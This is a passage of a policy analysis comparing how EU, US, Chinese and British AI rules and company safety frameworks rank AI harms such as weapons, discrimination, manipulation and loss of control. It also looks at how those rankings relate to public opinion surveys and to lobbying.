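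A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models has its own deadlines, and companies can use the code to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Its drafters expected the safety rules to cover only 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*.

| Incident | AI Act (high-risk systems) | Code (most advanced models) |
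|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Breach of EU law that harms people in several countries | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

Urgency explains better than severity why the table gives a power failure a shorter deadline than a death. A failing power grid or a stolen model can go on hurting people, and a quick report may let the authorities limit the damage. A company may also need several days to find out whether its system contributed to a patient's death. Among harms that are already complete, though, the deadlines do put death above injury and discrimination.

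The two-day rule for breaches across several countries is an exception. If a biased system rejected applicants in one country, the deadline might be 15 days, but if it did so in several countries, the deadline could be two days. Discrimination on that scale can therefore rank above an individual death.

### How discrimination left the compulsory list

The code requires companies to assess four risks for every model it covers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, companies must define measurable levels, including at least one the model has not reached.

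Large-scale discrimination was once on the main list of systemic risks, in the first draft from November 2024 (DLA Piper, 2024). The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, wanted a broader entry and asked the drafters to drop the words "large-scale" (CDT, 2024). It argued that they were ranking theoretical risks highly because of their potentially catastrophic scope, and asked them to weigh probability and severity explicitly.

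In the third draft, published in March 2025, the drafters instead moved discrimination to a list of risks that companies could choose to assess, as Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* describes. The list also included privacy and threats to democratic processes.

According to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, seven members of the European Parliament who had helped lead its work on the AI Act wrote to the European Commission. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), they called the change "dangerous, undemocratic" and wrote that the lawmakers had never intended it. CAIDP, a policy group that took part in the drafting, also objected. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter, added that child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images had become optional too. Sixteen months later, lawmakers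 banned AI tools for making both.

The dispute was partly about what the law means. The Act defines systemic risk as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) attributed the change to a narrow reading of this definition, under which advanced capabilities must cause the risk. Weaker models can discriminate too, so on that reading discrimination may not qualify, however much harm it does. The critics noted that the same definition mentions negative effects on fundamental rights, and that the Act's introduction gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk.

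The final code, from July 2025, is a partial compromise. When companies look for further systemic risks, they must draw on a list of examples that includes discrimination and privacy. "Discriminatory bias" is also on a list of possible causes of such risks. But a company can skip the remaining steps if it concludes that its model's bias is not a systemic risk, and it cannot reach that conclusion about weapons. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that Brando Benifei, one of the members of Parliament who led the negotiations on the Act, said they had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and that model providers had won important concessions.

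### Deaths and dollars in American law

California and New York define the worst harms with numbers. California's law on advanced AI models, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The New York figures below come from the original bill, before that agreement. The table also includes OpenAI's definition of severe harm from April 2025 and the top level of the Delphi scale.

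| Text | Term | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | Critical harm | At least 100 dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Delphi scale | Catastrophic | More than a million dead | At least $100 billion |

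An event with 50 victims can count as a "catastrophe" in California. If all 50 die, the Delphi scale's threshold is about 20,000 times higher. California's figures also equate each victim with about $20 million, while the Delphi threshold implies $100,000 per death. Because the definitions differ this much, estimates of "catastrophic risk" from these sources aren't directly comparable.

Besides its numerical thresholds, the California definition requires that the harm come from a single incident and that the model have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. It would not cover a biased lending model that cost minority borrowers $2 billion, or a medical chatbot whose bad advice killed 60 people one at a time over several years.

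California's penalties, at up to $1 million per violation, are also much smaller than the EU's. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. As in the EU, the shortest deadline applies when a warning could still prevent harm.

### China's two lists

China's standard for the content of generative AI has a different order. The *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which a government standards committee published in February 2024, lists 31 risks in five groups. Companies test their systems with a bank of questions and keep a list of sensitive keywords, and the minimum number of each differs by group.

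| Group | Risks | Test questions per risk | Keywords per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political and other content contrary to "core socialist values" | 8 | 50 | 200 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 100 |
| Commercial violations, such as stolen trade secrets | 5 | 20 | No minimum |
| Violations of other people's rights, including privacy and health | 7 | 20 | No minimum |
| Inaccurate or unreliable answers in specialized services | 2 | 20 | No minimum |

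The first group includes inciting people to overthrow the political system and damaging the country's image, along with terrorism and violence. Discrimination follows closely, ahead of privacy, whereas the European code lists both only as examples of further risks. Some of the difference may be practical, since keyword filters catch banned slogans more easily than privacy violations. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

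China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which the same committee published in 2024 and revised in September 2025, is much broader. It covers bias, privacy, job losses and emotional dependence on chatbots, and the revised version gives more attention to losing control of AI and to the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It is a guide rather than a law, and it sets no thresholds for harm measured in deaths or money. The content standard has more direct effects because companies use it to prepare for the official review that many public chatbots must pass.

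### New priorities at the British and American institutes

The United Kingdom and the United States changed the priorities of their AI safety institutes in 2025. In February, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would focus on the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

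In June the US government renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce department told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. A month later, the White House's AI Action Plan called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's main guide to managing AI risks.

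That last change runs counter to Pew's 2024 surveys, in which both experts and the public ranked inaccurate information among their top three concerns. It may be closer to the views of Republicans, who are less likely than Democrats to consider AI's risks very serious, but none of the polls shows how Republicans rank misinformation against other AI harms.

### What triggers the strongest safeguards at AI companies

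Leading AI companies publish policies that tie extra safeguards to what a model can do. The table shows which capabilities had formal thresholds in the 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Capability or harm | OpenAI (April) | Anthropic (May) | Google DeepMind (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
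| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Speeding up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Under review, no formal threshold | Yes |
| Manipulation | Removed | No | Added |
| Discrimination, privacy loss, job loss | No | No | No |

Concern about weapons has already triggered these safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical knowledge make such weapons.

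The companies disagree about manipulation. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risks, along with cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion, which OpenAI now handles in other ways, such as banning the use of its products for political campaigns and investigating influence operations. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations.

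OpenAI's criteria help explain why it removed persuasion from the risks it tracks. To qualify for tracking, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do before, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Propaganda that slowly wears down trust in elections could be very severe and still fail the last criterion. OpenAI could therefore have removed persuasion without considering manipulation mild. Since the removal, a model's persuasive ability no longer triggers the framework's safeguards before release.

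The European code partly reverses that decision. According to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*, OpenAI and Google agreed to the code, while Meta refused, arguing that it went far beyond the Act. As a signatory, OpenAI must assess harmful manipulation in Europe even though its own framework no longer tracks it.

All three companies also prohibit users from discriminating or invading people's privacy with their products. But the frameworks govern whether and how a company releases a model, so the harms that trigger them have more influence over the company's largest decisions.

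### Which groups' orderings the texts resemble

The newest EU bans have the clearest public support. People in Schoenebeck and colleagues' harassment survey rated sharing sexual photos without consent as the worst case, and Americans in Jiang and colleagues' study ranked child exploitation imagery first. Neither study was about AI, but the injury to the victim is similar.

The bans on surveillance and manipulation also fit public concerns fairly well. The German public rated AI that supervises private life as the second worst of 12 harms, and Americans were most concerned about AI that impersonates people. The high-risk list fits less well. Hiring, credit and welfare systems are on it largely because they might treat people unfairly, yet in every country in the KPMG study, people were least concerned about either bias or environmental damage. The list is closer to the views of American experts,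 who ranked bias higher than the public did.

The European code, the California law and the company frameworks are closest to the ranking by the mostly North American and European Delphi panel, which also put weapons and dangerous capabilities above discrimination and privacy loss. The match is incomplete because the panel's top five also included power centralization and competitive dynamics. The code includes concentration of power only as an example, and one company cannot fix a race between companies by changing its own model.

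The code was finished in July 2025 and the panel's first round began that September, so the code's drafters cannot have copied the panel. Both groups more likely drew on the same research community. The texts also look less like the views of AI researchers in general, few of whom named existential risk as their greatest worry in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues.

Loss of control worries the public as well as experts. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, the fear Americans most wanted money spent on was AI operating without human oversight. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to prioritize human control. The same share wanted it to protect workers, but none of these texts puts worker protection in its top tier.

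China's content standard is hard to match with anyone's ordering of harms, because none of the surveys asked Chinese people how bad it would be for a chatbot to criticize the political system. If asked, they might not have felt free to answer.

### Who drafted the texts and who lobbied

The European Commission appointed independent experts from industry, academia and policymaking to lead the drafting of its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) drew on nearly 430 submissions from companies, academics and civil society groups. Access varied by group. According to the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), model providers and member states were to have their own workshops after the third draft, and the drafters planned additional ones for civil society groups and for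 companies that build on the models.

This is weak evidence that companies determined the order of harms. The model providers had an interest in a short list of compulsory risks, and they got one. But the risks that remained are expensive to test for, and the drafters had a legal argument for leaving discrimination out. Euronews (2025) quoted Laura Lazaro Cabrera of CDT's European branch as saying the third draft confirmed fears that assessing the most serious risks to fundamental rights would stay optional. Her group had objected to earlier drafts too, so the drafters knew about the problem and still kept the assessment optional.

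The effects of lobbying are easier to see in the AI Act itself. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had urged EU officials not to classify general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk, and the final Act put such models under separate rules. Other companies and some governments wanted the same thing, so OpenAI's own influence is uncertain.

The 2026 amendments gave several sides part of what they wanted. Companies got more time to comply with the rules for high-risk systems, and Members of Parliament got a ban on "nudification" apps. In PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, called the ban a key part of its mandate. Lawmakers also rejected a Commission proposal to let companies skip public registration for systems the companies themselves judged not to be high-risk. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st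 reading/single reading* (2026) records 423 votes for the package, 57 against and 174 abstentions.

In 2024, before California passed SB 53, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill after strong opposition from much of the technology industry. He then asked a group of academics for advice. SB 53 drew on their report, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. SB 53 differs from the vetoed bill much more in what it requires of developers than in how it ranks harms, because the earlier bill also focused on mass casualties, weapons and cyberattacks.

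### When companies and officials asked the public

Few of these texts involved asking a cross-section of the public, which is different from consulting organizations. The companies' experiments mostly concerned how a chatbot should behave.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The public's rules overlapped by about half with the rules Anthropic wrote itself. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's version. In 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for people with disabilities, to the rules for its actual product.

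OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to develop ways of gathering public views. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge chatbot answers, compared their preferences with its own rules and changed some of those rules. Both companies acted on part of what they heard, but neither asked participants which harms should trigger the strongest safeguards. The companies also decided which suggestions to adopt.

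European officials have left room for public judgment without requiring much of it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists surveys and interviews with ordinary people among the ways companies can gather information about risks, but companies may use expert interviews instead. The AI Act goes further by requiring the EU's AI Office to develop an "objective and participative methodology" for evaluating risk levels. This methodology is meant to guide the regular reviews of the bans and the high-risk list, so it could give the public real influence. But the Act does not specify who should participate, and consulting companies and campaign groups might be enough to meet the requirement.

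### Reasons to depart from public opinion

Ranking harms in the same order as a survey would not necessarily make a law better, because lawmakers have to consider likelihood as well as severity, and most surveys measure only concern. If experts have good evidence that a widely feared harm is very unlikely, regulators may reasonably spend their time on something else.

This argument can justify putting weapons above bias if the Delphi panel's estimates are right. If the much lower forecasts of catastrophe are closer to the truth, it supports CDT's complaint that the code's drafters gave too much weight to theoretical dangers. The final code requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but the drafters did not publish such estimates for the four risks they chose. CDT had asked for explicit estimates, which would at least have shown which assumption the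 drafters relied on.

Some harms are also easier to regulate than others. Inspectors can test whether a model gives instructions for making a nerve agent, and a court can establish whether an app produces sexual images of real people. But nobody can test before a model's release how lonely it will make people or how many jobs it will eliminate. Governments may address job loss better through taxes, training and unemployment benefits, so the absence of job loss from AI safety laws does not prove that lawmakers ignore it.

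AI laws also leave out some harms because existing laws already cover them. Europe and the United States banned employers from discriminating by race or sex before they used AI, and California has separate civil rights regulations on automated hiring. Repeating these rules in a law about advanced models might add little. The Digital Omnibus follows the same reasoning for physical injury by leaving most AI in machinery to the EU's machinery law.

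For discrimination, however, the argument holds only if the other laws work. A rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved, which makes an ordinary discrimination claim hard to bring. The AI Act's high-risk rules were supposed to help, but lawmakers have postponed them until December 2027. Until then, the case for leaving discrimination off the code's compulsory list is weaker than when the drafters made their choice.

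The strongest reason for laws to depart from public opinion is that rights protect people whom a majority might overlook. Bias ranks low in most national surveys, but it often hurts minorities, whose answers have little effect on a national average. In Britain, for example, Black respondents were more concerned than the public as a whole about AI that assesses welfare claims. A government that followed the average would therefore give less protection to the people most likely to need it.

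Rights can conflict, so they do not always settle which harm should rank as worse. To find out whether a system treats ethnic groups differently, a company may need data on people's ethnicity, which EU privacy law protects especially strictly. The Commission proposed giving companies more freedom to use such data to correct bias. Parliament and the member states allowed this use for more kinds of AI than before, but only where strictly necessary. They had to decide how much privacy to give up to reduce discrimination, and none of the surveys had measured public opinion on that trade-off.
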